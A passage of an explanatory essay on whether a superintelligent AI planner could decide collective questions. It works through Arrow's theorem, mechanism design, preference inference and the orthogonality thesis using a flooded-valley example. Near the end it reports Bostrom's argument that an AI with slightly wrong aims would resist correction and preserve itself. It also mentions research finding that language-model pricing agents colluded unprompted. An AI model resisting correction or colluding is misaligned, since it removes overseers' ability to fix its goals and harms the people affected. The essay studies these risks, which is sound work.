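Suppose the farmer and the shopkeeper are decisive together. Both prefer compensation to moving, so the collective ranking puts compensation above moving. Only the farmer prefers the levee to moving. If the collective ranking also puts the levee above moving, the farmer has prevailed against both of the others. If it doesn't, moving ranks at least as high as the levee, and compensation, which ranks above moving, must also rank above the levee. Only the shopkeeper prefers compensation to the levee, so she has prevailed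 against both of the others. Either way, one person has outweighed everyone else on some pair of options.

That person's power then spreads to every other pair. Suppose the farmer prevails on the levee against moving. By independence, he prevails there whatever anyone thinks of compensation. Now suppose he ranks the levee first, moving second and compensation third, while the others both rank moving first. The levee comes above moving because the farmer prevails there, and moving comes above compensation because everyone agrees. So the levee comes above compensation, whatever the others think about that pair. Similar steps cover the remaining pairs and make the farmer a dictator. For larger groups, two parts of the group take the places of the farmer and the shopkeeper, and the argument repeats until one person is left.

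None of this depends on who runs the procedure. It applies to a returning officer with a box of ballots and to a superintelligence that has read everyone's mind, provided they work from rankings alone. Greater intelligence gives no escape, just as no mathematician will ever be clever enough to find an even prime number larger than two. A system could ignore people's rankings and use its own, but it would then break the unanimity condition whenever everyone disagreed with it. (Arrow's dictator is one of the people whose preferences count, not the machine that counts them.)

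The theorem constrains democracies just as much. The political scientist William Riker argued in 1982 that it makes the idea of government by the will of the people incoherent. Even if he was right, the argument doesn't help supporters of handover, because a machine that consulted the same rankings would have no coherent popular will to carry out either. In *Social choice and social welfare*, the economist Amartya Sen is much more hopeful. He thinks the theorem has greatly strengthened people's ability to reason about collective decisions by showing what they have to give up.

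### Which condition to give up

Sometimes people's preferences are similar enough for majority voting to work. If the only question is how high to build the levee, each resident probably has a favourite height and likes other heights less the further they are from it. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that, with an odd number of voters, the middle voter's favourite then beats every alternative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence that discussion sometimes brings preferences closer to this pattern. A very capable system might help by explaining the options clearly or by inventing a better one, such as a levee that spares the shop. Arrow's theorem takes the list of options as given, but a new option that everyone prefers would settle the disagreement.

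When real conflicts remain, most theorists would give up independence. Conitzer and colleagues describe this as the general lesson of the research that followed Arrow. In *Individual and Social Welfare*, Pearce (2021) calls imposing independence on ethical judgements at all an unfortunate idea, and blames the influence of logical positivism, a philosophy that accepted only what people could observe or prove. But under a rule without independence, such as a Borda count, adding or removing a losing option can change the winner, so whoever draws up the list of options gains influence. Voters can also gain by misreporting their preferences.

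Residents could also grade the options instead of ranking them. If they call each option "good", "acceptable" or "terrible", a rule that compares the options' median grades meets all of Arrow's conditions, reworded to apply to grades. Arrow acknowledged in a 2012 interview that his theorem had left out grading. But the rule works only if people mean roughly the same thing by "terrible", and assuming that they do is already a modest comparison of different people's feelings.

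### When consistent people form an inconsistent group

Groups can also have trouble judging facts. Suppose three experts agree that the residents should move if and only if a severe flood is likely and no affordable levee would hold it back.

| | Is a severe flood likely? | Would every affordable levee fail? | Should the residents move? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second expert | Yes | No | No |
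| Third expert | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each expert is consistent, but the majority accepts both reasons for moving and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. It belongs to the theory of combining opinions on logically connected issues (Grossi and Pigozzi, *Judgment Aggregation*, 2014). Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that no procedure can always avoid such inconsistency if it lets members hold any consistent set of opinions, gives a verdict on every question, counts all members equally and treats every question in the same way.

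Here supporters of a single decision-maker have a real point. A system with one consistent set of beliefs could not accept both reasons and reject the conclusion. A parliament can, and real ones sometimes vote for higher spending, lower taxes and a balanced budget. (A superintelligence built as a parliament of many systems would lose this advantage.)

Consistent judgments can still be inaccurate, however. The first expert alone would be consistent but might be wrong about the flood. The panel can also be consistent by voting either only on the two reasons, in which case the residents move, or only on the conclusion, in which case they stay. A superintelligence using the panel's opinions would have to choose between the same two methods, unless it could judge the flood and the levee better by itself.

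### Comparing what people gain and lose

Rankings leave out how much people care. The farmer might be desperate to avoid moving, while the shopkeeper has only a mild preference among the three options. If everyone's welfare could be measured on a common scale, a decision could take these differences into account.

| | Levee | Compensation | Moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmer | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Shopkeeper | 3 | 5 | 4 |
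| Teacher | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Total | 18 | 15 | 10 |
| Lowest score | 3 | 4 | 0 |

These numbers match the rankings that produced the cycle, but the cycle has gone. The levee gives the highest total.

Arrow thought that comparing one person's welfare with another's had no meaning, so he left such comparisons out. Sen put them back in and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains, showed in 1970 that measuring the strength of each person's preferences doesn't remove the impossibility unless the measurements can be compared between people. With comparisons, several reasonable procedures meet all of Arrow's conditions. If it makes sense to compare gains and losses, a government can choose the option with the largest total welfare. If it makes sense to compare how well off people are, it can follow a principle associated with the philosopher John Rawls and choose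 the option that is best for whoever ends up worst off, which in the example is compensation.

A superintelligence might be far better than any government at estimating such numbers. It could notice that the farmer's protests reflect a deep attachment and that the shopkeeper's are mostly bargaining. But measuring welfare also requires deciding what to measure. Welfare could mean pleasant experience, satisfied desires, or things such as health and freedom that are good for people whether they want them or not. Comparing people's welfare is hardest if it is an experience that only the person having it can observe. If it is the satisfaction of desires, someone who has learned to expect very little may appear to be doing well.

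A seemingly technical choice of scale can change the answer. One common method scores each person's favourite option as 1 and their least favourite as 0. For the levee, compensation and moving, the farmer's scores then become 1, 0.6 and 0, the shopkeeper's 0, 1 and 0.5, and the teacher's 0.5, 0 and 1. The totals are 1.5, 1.6 and 1.5, so compensation wins. This scale gives the shopkeeper's mild preferences the same weight as the farmer's strong ones. Some people would call that unfair to the farmer, while others would say that everyone deserves an equal say however strongly they feel.

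### Harsanyi's weighted sum

The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that, under certain assumptions, every reasonable way of combining people's welfare amounts to adding it up. He assumed that each person's preferences between risky prospects follow the standard rules of rational choice, so that the value of a gamble is the average value of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. He assumed the same about the preferences of society, or of whoever decides for it. Finally, he assumed that if every person is indifferent between two prospects, society is too. It follows that social welfare W has the form

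W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ,

apart from a constant that makes no difference, where U₁ to Uₙ are the people's utilities and a₁ to aₙ are fixed weights.

In outline, the proof starts from the premise that society is indifferent whenever everyone is, so W can depend only on the individual utilities. If a coin toss decides between two policies, each person's utility from the toss is halfway between their utilities from the two policies, and W must also be halfway between its two values. A function of the individual utilities that always averages this way must be a weighted sum of them.

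The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that Harsanyi's assumptions ignore the value of giving people a fair chance. If two equally deserving people need the last seat in a rescue helicopter, a coin toss scores no higher in the weighted sum than simply giving the seat to one of them, though many people think the toss is fairer. Harsanyi's argument also requires everyone to agree about the probabilities, and it generally fails when people disagree about both facts and values. A superintelligence that everyone trusted could help by giving them all the same forecasts.

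But Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine how large the weights should be. Suppose policy X would give one group 10 units of welfare and another group 2, while policy Y would give them 4 and 7.

| | First group | Second group | Total with equal weights | Total with double weight for the second group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy X | 10 | 2 | 12 | 14 |
| Policy Y | 4 | 7 | 11 | 18 |

With equal weights, X is better, but Y is better once the second group's weight exceeds 1.2 times the first's, so a fairly small disagreement about weights can reverse the decision. If the figures are averages per person and the second group is a quarter larger, even "equal weights" is ambiguous. It could mean counting groups equally, as the US Senate does with states, which favours X, or counting people equally, which favours Y.

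### Are the weights a fact or a choice?

Some disputes about weights are factual. If the second group is poorer, an extra pound probably does its members more good, and a system with better evidence could estimate how much more. But once the numbers measure welfare instead of money, the remaining dispute is moral. More data about the valley will not settle whether helping the worst-off matters more than helping others by the same amount, or whether a person born a century from now counts as much as one alive today.

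If there are moral facts, a superintelligence might discover the right weights to give people's competing wants, just as it might discover a proof. If there are none, somebody has to choose the weights. People today don't know which is true, and Steingrüber and Baum argue that this uncertainty leaves a "justificatory gap". A government that could prove its values were objectively correct could justify imposing them. Since no government can, supporters of democratic control hope to fill the gap with a political justification, by giving the people affected a say.

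A machine could try to discover the weights that people would choose for themselves. This seems promising for narrow questions, but Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, argue that a collective will does not exist independently of the procedure used to represent it. Polls, elections and AI summaries produce different pictures of what the public wants, just as three respectable procedures produced three different winners in the example of the 23 voters. Revel and Pénigaud recommend using AI summaries to guide public discussion, not to make binding decisions.

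Voting on the weights would bring back the original problem. Suppose three groups must divide the total weight among themselves, and each wants as much as possible. Whatever the division, two of the groups can outvote the third and take part of its share, so a majority will always support changing it.

A modest version of the premise of Answers is still true. A policy that gave the two groups 11 and 8 would be better than both X and Y under any weights, as long as both groups have some weight. A more intelligent system should be good at finding policies that are better under nearly every set of values, and existing governments probably miss many of them. When the choice is between X and Y, however, the system can calculate what each set of weights implies, but its intelligence doesn't show which set to use.

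### What AI researchers have done with these results

AI companies already combine conflicting preferences when they train their systems. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, one model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and the company trains the main model to give answers that score well on those predictions. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (Mishra, 2023) applies Arrow's theorem to this method and concludes that no single voting rule can align AI democratically with everyone. It also uses Sen's "liberal paradox", which shows that unanimity can conflict with even minimal personal rights.

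In Sen's example, two people called Prude and Lewd have one copy of a scandalous novel. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. If each has the right to decide about his own reading, then nobody reading it ranks above Prude reading it, because Prude prefers that, and Lewd reading it ranks above nobody reading it, because Lewd prefers that. But both of them prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it. These three rankings form a cycle, so whichever outcome is chosen, another ranks above it.

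Mishra concluded from this that an AI system trained democratically will always violate somebody's private preferences. He recommended that companies disclose their voting rules and build systems for particular groups of users. Disclosure is sensible, but his conclusion goes too far. Arrow's and Sen's theorems show only that certain conditions can't all hold for every possible set of preferences, so an actual set may produce no conflict. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (January 2026) also uses Arrow's theorem to argue that human preferences don't add up to a coherent goal for AI, though it accepts that overall human welfare can still rise.

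Conitzer and colleagues responded more constructively, by asking which voting rule suits which purpose and whether everyone's feedback should count equally, since some people know more than others and some only repeat what they have heard. Steingrüber and Baum add that the training method doesn't settle that second question, because it can give a machine either experts' values or the public's, depending on whose comparisons the company collects.

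More recent work has identified the voting rule that companies have been using, mostly unintentionally. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model, the standard method ranks answers exactly as a Borda count would. It therefore favours answers that few people dislike over answers that some love and others hate. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) compares the training objective to a "hidden ballot box".

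Adding near-copies of one answer to this hidden vote can change the scores of the others, and language models produce near-copies all the time. The method can even rank one answer below another when everyone prefers the first, because one limited set of parameters has to fit all the comparisons at once, and the best overall fit may get a unanimous pair wrong. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) is part of a growing effort to guarantee conditions like unanimity during training.

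Comparisons also don't show how much people care. If 60 people slightly prefer one answer and 40 strongly prefer another, the votes are the same as if the 60 cared strongly and the 40 slightly, although the answer with the higher total welfare may be different. Halpern and colleagues report a limit on what any method can achieve when each person makes only one comparison, which depends on how reliably people pick the answer they like better, measured by η. When η is large, the best possible answer can, in the worst case, provide about η/2 times as much welfare as the method's choice, or roughly ten times as much at η = 20. Processing the votes more intelligently cannot overcome this limit, but asking better questions can. Under some further conditions, two comparisons from each person provide enough information to pursue any chosen measure of social welfare.

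A newer training method handles cycles by choosing at random, using probabilities that no other set of probabilities would beat, on average, in a majority vote. For the farmer, the shopkeeper and the teacher, it would give each of the three options a one-in-three chance. That seems reasonable for a chatbot, which answers the same question thousands of times and can reflect several views. It is less attractive for a one-time decision such as whether to move the people of a valley.

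*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) shows how simple the calculation can become once someone has chosen the objective. In its model, maximising social welfare is a linear optimisation problem, like Shalizi's planning problem. Developers can build in other social objectives too, but they still have to choose which one they want. The paper illustrates the effects with real people's preferences about allocating kidneys and distributing donated food, among other things.

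Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, thought it would be a mistake to give a powerful system any single objective. He suspected that AI could avoid Arrow's theorem, since a machine might be able to compare people's welfare. He was more worried about decisions that affect who will exist. A system that maximised total welfare would choose 1.1 billion people with lives barely worth living, at 0.1 units each, over a million very happy people at 100 units each. A system that maximised average welfare would sooner add a thousand people in torment, at −100 each, to the million happy people than add another million at 90, because the larger group would lower the average more. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved that every complete ranking of populations has some implication that most people find unacceptable.

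Eckersley proposed letting the system be uncertain about which outcome is better. Theorems like Arrhenius's show that appealing principles rank outcomes in a circle, each at least as good as the last. Eckersley proved that the system must be uncertain about at least two of the comparisons in such a circle, because if it were uncertain about only one, the others would settle it. When its objective gives no answer, the system could do nothing, ask people, choose at random or look for a better option, but he thought none of these was ideal. A ruling system that asked people every time would also hand back some of the most important decisions.

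## Would people tell the planner the truth?

Even if the valley's residents agreed on how much each person's welfare should count, the planner would still need to know what each of them stood to gain or lose. The residents know this best, but they have reasons to misreport it. If the planner adds up everyone's scores, a farmer whose honest score for the levee is 10 does better by claiming 100.

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies this problem. A mechanism is a procedure that turns what people say or do into a decision, and sometimes into payments. It is incentive compatible if people do best by telling the truth.

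### A vote that rewards a false ballot

Suppose the farmer, the shopkeeper and the teacher, whose preferences form a cycle, vote first between the levee and compensation, and then between the winner and moving. If everyone votes honestly, moving, the farmer's last choice, wins. But if the farmer votes for compensation in the first round, compensation wins both rounds, and he gets his second choice.

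Changing the voting rule doesn't solve this. In *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, Gibbard (1973) proved what is now called the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which Mark Satterthwaite proved independently. Like Arrow's theorem, it applies to a whole class of voting rules, in this case every rule in which at least three options can win, voters may rank them in any order, and chance plays no part. Any such rule either has a dictator, a voter whose favourite always wins, or sometimes lets a voter gain by misreporting their preferences. Gibbard derived the theorem from a broader result about games, so replacing the ballot with a questionnaire or a long conversation with an AI would not guarantee that each person has a best answer regardless of what others say.

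The theorem shows that lying sometimes helps the liar, but not how often. The farmer had to know how his neighbours would vote, and in an electorate of millions a single vote rarely changes the result. AI advisers could make it easier to work out when lying would help, though. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026), language-model agents that knew everyone's preferences took part in the Boston mechanism, an assignment rule that gives priority to people who rank a place first. Agents that misreported their preferences got better matches. Under a more complicated rule, misreporting often backfired.

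Some procedures fall outside the theorem. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* shows that in its model nobody gains by lying under a random dictatorship, which picks one person at random and follows their preferences. The same is true if people vote on each question separately and the procedure counts only which side they are on. Exaggerating doesn't help then because the procedure ignores how strongly people feel, but a planner needs that information to maximise total welfare.

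### Paying for honesty

The economists William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves developed a way of charging people that reveals how strongly they feel. Vickrey's version is an auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Someone who values a painting at £100 gains nothing by bidding £90, because her bid affects whether she wins but not what she pays if she does. The general Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) rule chooses the option with the highest total reported value, and charges each person the amount by which their participation reduces the total reported value to everyone else.

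Suppose three farms are considering a £90,000 pumping station and would split the cost equally.

| | Value of the station | Share of the cost | Net gain | VCG charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low farm | £70,000 | £30,000 | £40,000 | £25,000 |
| Middle farm | £20,000 | £30,000 | −£10,000 | £0 |
| Hill farm | £15,000 | £30,000 | −£15,000 | £0 |

The net gains add up to £15,000, so the farms should build the station. Without the low farm, the other two would refuse and save £25,000 between them, so the low farm pays a £25,000 charge on top of its share. Neither of the other farms changes the decision, so neither pays a charge. If the hill farm claimed a loss of £35,000, it would block the station and save £15,000. But blocking it would cost the other two a combined £30,000, which the hill farm would have to pay as a charge, leaving it £15,000 worse off than if it had told the truth.

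To keep everyone honest, the group generally has to give up the £25,000, because handing it back could give someone a reason to lie again. The rule also measures how much people care by how much they would pay, so a rich farm can outbid a poor one that needs the station more.

Groups can cheat, too. If the middle and hill farms each claim a loss of £50,000, they block the station and neither pays anything. Either claim alone would have blocked the station, so neither farm changes the decision given the other's claim.

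Researchers have begun to apply these ideas to AI. Most earlier work on training models from people's comparisons assumed that people answer honestly. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) instead uses VCG payments to give them a reason to. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) describes an auction in which language models bid for influence over the next word or word fragment of a text. It also reports that language models that set prices for competing sellers end up charging more than a competitive market would allow, without being told to collude. If people's AI agents learned to cooperate as easily when reporting to a planner, VCG would be a poor safeguard.

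### One buyer and one seller

A planner could use haggling, auctions, a year of interviews or many other procedures, too many to examine one by one. Economists use a shortcut called the revelation principle, which Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) explain in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*. When a procedure is in equilibrium, each participant does the best they can given what the others do. A coordinator could replace that procedure by asking everyone privately for the truth, working out what they would have done in the original, and carrying out the result. Telling the truth would then be an equilibrium too, because anyone who could gain by lying to the coordinator could also have gained by acting differently in the original procedure.

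The revelation principle means that if no questionnaire that people would answer truthfully can achieve a result, no other procedure can achieve it in equilibrium either. It doesn't make people more honest in any useful sense, because the coordinator does the bluffing they would otherwise have done.

Myerson and Satterthwaite used the principle to study the simplest possible trade, in which one person might sell one object to another. Each knows what the object is worth to them, but not what it is worth to the other. The two values are independent, and the ranges they could fall in overlap. The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem says that no procedure can then meet all four of these conditions:

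- Both people do best by telling the truth if the other does.
- Neither expects to lose by taking part.
- No outsider puts in money.
- The sale happens whenever the buyer values the object more than the seller does.

In the standard case, the buyer's value v and the seller's value c are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A sale creates a gain of v − c. If every sale with v > c happens, the expected gain for a given v is v²/2, and averaging over v gives 1/6.

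The VCG rule would make both people honest by having the buyer pay c and the seller receive v. If v is 0.8 and c is 0.5, the buyer pays 0.5, the seller gets 0.8, and an outsider has to supply the missing 0.3. The textbook chapter *18.2 Myerson-Satterthwaite Theorem* explains that full honesty requires giving each side the entire gain from trade, which adds up to twice what the trade creates. The subsidy therefore equals the gain from trade, which averages 1/6.

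Without a subsidy, some worthwhile sales have to fail. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that, for honesty and voluntary participation to be compatible here, the average of

2(v − c) − 1

over all completed sales must be at least zero, so the average gap between the two values must be at least 1/2. Suppose a sale happens only when the gap is at least t. The average gap among completed sales is then (1 + 2t)/3. If every worthwhile sale happens, t is 0 and the average is 1/3, which is too small. It reaches 1/2 when t is 1/4. The probability of a sale is then (1 − t)²/2, or 9/32, and multiplying by the average gap gives an expected gain of 9/64. That is about 84 per cent of the possible 1/6, and no other scheme that meets the first three conditions does better.

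Ordinary bargaining can reach this limit. Suppose the buyer and seller each name a price at the same time, and trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. In one equilibrium, a buyer who values the item at 0.7 offers 0.55, and a seller who values it at 0.5 asks for about 0.58. They don't trade, although both could have gained.

A superintelligent designer with no more information about the two people could not raise the 84 per cent, because the limit comes from what they know and the designer doesn't. The limit does assume that they reason correctly about each other. *Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading* (Crawford, 2015) shows that if each expects the other to name a price at random, the midpoint procedure produces a sale only when the gap is at least 1/2, so the expected gain is only 1/12. If each instead expects the other to make that assumption,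 the expected gain is above the limit of 9/64. A designer who could predict such mistakes might therefore beat the limit by exploiting them.

There are other ways around the theorem. The textbook notes that the loss per person shrinks towards zero as the number of buyers and sellers grows, so a planner would have little trouble with wheat. But a valley has only one levee to decide on, and Myerson and Satterthwaite cite a similar theorem for goods that people share. A planner could also make participation compulsory. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet had already designed an efficient procedure that gives people reason to be honest and needs no subsidy, but some people would expect to lose by taking part. Any government, not only a ruling AI, could force them to take part.

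### Could the planner skip the questions?

Supporters of handover can reply that a superintelligence could infer what people want from what they buy, write and do, without asking them, and so remove the private information on which these theorems depend. This would work if it learned enough. For example, if it knew that the buyer's value was between 0.6 and 0.8 and the seller's between 0.3 and 0.5, it could set a price of 0.55, and both would accept without reporting anything.

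Language models can already do some of this. *GUIDE* (Tiwari, 2026) describes a system that chooses which questions to ask a person and builds a model of their preferences from the answers. In tests on choosing investments, it made better recommendations early in the conversation than other methods did. But the users were simulated, so they had no reason to mislead the system, such as protecting a pension.

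Predicting real individuals has proved harder. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave language models each person's answers to more than 500 questions and had these "digital twins" predict that person's answers in 19 new studies. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the twins' accuracy was 0.748. Models that knew only demographic facts scored 0.746, a model that knew nothing about the person scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629. The correlation between the twins' answers and the real ones averaged only 0.20. The twins' average answer was only about as close to the human average as the average from a survey of ten people would be.

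*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) similarly found that models' predictions often stay close to what is typical of the population, so a low average error doesn't show that they capture what is distinctive about an individual. Better models given years of a person's purchases and messages would probably be more accurate than twins built from questionnaires.

Even perfect prediction would not reveal what people want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, imagine an observer who knows what a person would do in every situation. Behaviour depends both on what someone wants and on how well they pursue it, and many combinations of the two produce the same behaviour. Suppose the teacher has stayed in the valley after three floods. She may want exactly what she has and be perfectly rational, she may want nothing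 in particular and stay out of habit, or she may want to leave but be as bad as possible at getting what she wants.

All three explanations fit everything she does, so more observation can't show which is right. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, because absurd explanations are among the simplest, and a sensible one has an opposite that is about equally simple. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer, "no matter how powerful" it becomes, must add assumptions about what counts as a mistake.

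People distinguish what others want from the mistakes they make all the time. Nobody thinks that a man who walks into a glass door wanted to hit his head. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about who is being irrational, and an AI system could learn such judgements from them. That is probably enough for cases like the glass door, but it is less useful for the teacher, whose neighbours may disagree about whether she is loyal or just putting off a difficult decision. A planner that decided she was putting it off could move her out against her will and say that it was giving her what she really wanted.

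### People who know that someone is watching

Inference becomes harder once people learn how the planner will use the results. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down when a government uses it for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Suppose the planner notices that people who love their homes spend more on repairs, and starts protecting the homes with the highest repair bills. Other people would then have a reason to spend more on repairs too, and the bills would become a worse sign of who loves their home. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026) gives the extreme case, in which a planner rewards something it can measure but not the other things that matter, and people put all their effort into what is measured.

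The American economist Robert Lucas made a related point in 1976, now called the Lucas critique. Patterns in past behaviour depend on the policies people expected at the time, so they are a poor guide to the effects of a new policy. For example, records may show that few people build on the valley's low ground. If the government builds a levee, people may start building there because they expect the levee to hold. A planner that relied on the records would then underestimate how much people would build, even though nobody had tried to deceive it.

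Several experiments have found that people change their behaviour for AI. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024), people played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and both get nothing if the other refuses. People who knew that their choices would train an AI refused more unfair offers, giving up money to do so. According to TRIADS, which funded the work, they did this even when they could not benefit from the AI later.

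The University of St. Gallen's *Artificial intelligence assessment changes human behaviour* reports that, across twelve studies with 13,342 people, job applicants consistently stressed their analytical skills when they thought an AI was assessing them. They also played down their intuition and emotions, according to Rotterdam School of Management.

In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) paid 208 people to write picture captions and told them whether ChatGPT or a person would judge the captions. Those with the AI judge wrote longer captions (251 characters on average, compared with 229) in less time, and quality was lower for a given length.

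A superintelligence could expect these reactions and correct for them. But once people know that the planner will act on their behaviour, their behaviour becomes a kind of report, and the revelation principle applies to inferring preferences from it as to any other procedure. Behaviour may still be more informative than words, because sending a false signal can mean paying to repair a roof you don't care about. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) describes a model of recommendation systems in which users choose what to watch partly to steer later suggestions, and the system ends up able to tell their tastes apart. The drawback is that people spend time and money sending signals.

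Keeping the method secret might prevent some of this, but *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (2025) notes that complete secrecy can harm even the institution that uses the algorithm. The method would also be hard to keep secret from other AI systems. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) argues that people, organisations and rival algorithms all adapt to a powerful system, so its presence always changes the world it faces.

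### Changing what people want

The planner might also change the preferences it is trying to learn. If persuading the farmer to want to move costs less than building a levee, a planner that aims only to satisfy preferences should persuade him. Its records would then show a satisfied farmer. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that a system may be manipulating someone if it steers them into situations where they act very badly by their own standards. The test seems sensible, but it requires already knowing the person's real preferences. A planner couldn't avoid all influence either, since schools and honest flood warnings also change what people want. Somebody has to decide which influences are acceptable, and whether the farmer's earlier or later wishes count.

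To remove private information altogether, the planner would need to know about people's health, debts and conversations. The most reliable evidence would come from moments when people thought nobody was watching, so the planner would have to watch them secretly or everywhere.

Besides embarrassing people, this would take away the bargaining power that private information gives them. Myerson and Satterthwaite consider a broker who controls all trade between the buyer and the seller and wants to maximise profit. In the standard case, the broker does best by allowing a sale only when v exceeds c by at least 1/2. On average, the broker then makes 1/24, and the buyer and seller together gain another 1/24. If the broker knew both values, it could complete every worthwhile sale, charge the buyer v and pay the seller c. The total gain would double to 1/6, and the broker would take all of it. A benevolent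 planner with the same knowledge could give the whole gain to the buyer and seller, but if it chose not to, they would have no private information to bargain with.

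## Would a more intelligent system have better aims, and could we tell?

Whether a planner used its knowledge of people for their benefit would depend on its aims. Many people hope that a system intelligent enough to run society could also work out how it ought to do so. If they are right, the premise of Aims would follow from the premise of Capacity, and supporters of handover would not have to prove Aims separately.

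### The orthogonality thesis

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) argues that a more intelligent system would not necessarily have better aims. Its orthogonality thesis holds that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goals might be, a final goal being one that an agent pursues for its own sake. For example, there could be a superintelligence whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay.

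Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which can serve any end. A chess program looks for moves that lead to a high score. If a programmer reverses the sign of the score, the same search finds effective ways to lose. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* defends a narrower version of the thesis, that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist. One of his examples is AIXI, an imaginary agent with unlimited computing power that always takes the action it expects to earn the most reward. AIXI's mathematics is the same whatever earns the reward.

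Bostrom allows some exceptions to the thesis. A very simple system couldn't hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is also only about what is possible, so it doesn't imply that a superintelligence would probably have strange goals. A system that learned from human writing might well start with fairly human ones. In 2012 Bostrom thought it would be easier to build an AI that counted grains of sand than one with human-like values. Language models have since learned a great deal about human norms without anyone having to list them. But a system can know what people value without valuing it, as a con artist can with his victims.

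### The moral realist's reply

Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. A realist could reply to Bostrom that a better reasoner would discover these truths, and that anyone who fully understood them would want to act on them.

This reply holds only if moral facts exist, high intelligence leads to an understanding of them, that understanding motivates the system, and the motive is stronger than whatever else the system wants. The philosopher David Hume thought that beliefs can motivate action only in combination with a desire. If he was right, a system could know that it ought to protect the valley and have no desire to do so.

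Bostrom's thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong. A system might have some other desire strong enough to override its moral beliefs, or it might become extremely intelligent without acquiring any. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his own pain except when it will come on a future Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit considers this irrational, but Bostrom points out that the man could still be extremely good at planning.

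A realist may insist that such a man isn't fully intelligent. That is a reasonable way to use the word, but it makes intelligence harder to demonstrate, because realists would need evidence of a system's moral insight as well as its mathematical proofs.

Philosophical Disquisitions (2014), a philosophy blog, notes that Bostrom's replies to critics assume final goals that are stable and overwhelming, and that he supposes only that a superintelligence could have such goals. That is enough to support a claim about what is possible, but it leaves open whether the systems that companies actually train would have goals like these. Bostrom himself observes that people often let their final goals drift, perhaps because they don't know exactly what those goals are.

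Even if the realist is right at every step, supporters of handover might not like the result. Handoverism, as Alexander describes it, keeps human interests first, but a system that discovered the moral truth might conclude that the suffering of wild animals counts as much as that of people, and turn the valley's farms into a wetland.

Intelligence could also make mistaken aims harder to correct. Bostrom argues that some intermediate goals are useful for almost any final goal. These include staying in operation and keeping one's present goals, because a future self with different goals would stop pursuing the current ones. There are exceptions, such as when an agent changes its goals so that others will trust its promises. But a system that started with slightly wrong aims would usually have a reason to stop people from correcting them, and a more intelligent system would be more likely to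 notice that reason.

### Letting people's better selves decide

If good aims don't come with intelligence, someone has to supply them. Writing a complete list of aims seems hopeless, because people can't state everything they care about and would disagree about what to include. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) instead proposes describing a procedure for finding the right aims.

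Yudkowsky begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. The diamond is in box B. Someone who wants to help Fred should consider both what he asked for and what he would choose if he knew where the diamond was, which Yudkowsky calls Fred's volition. Similarly, a farmer who asks for a levee because he expects it to hold may not want one that will fail.

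For humanity as a whole, the procedure would extrapolate from people as they are now. It would work out what they would wish if they knew more and thought faster, if they were more like the people they want to be, and if they had developed further together. The AI would then act where these wishes agreed, and leave options open where they didn't. Yudkowsky describes three things that can make a wish less reliable as a guide:

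- Spread, when the extrapolation could easily have come out differently.
- Muddle, when the person's wishes contradict each other, as when someone would complain about getting a banana and also about not getting one.
- Distance, when the wish would be hard to explain to the person as they are today.

These problems matter less for a warning than for a positive instruction. Suppose people's distant future selves would probably place enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive can understand. Yudkowsky thinks this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. If people's wishes turned out to be too chaotic, the AI should ask a programmer, suspend itself or shut down rather than guess.

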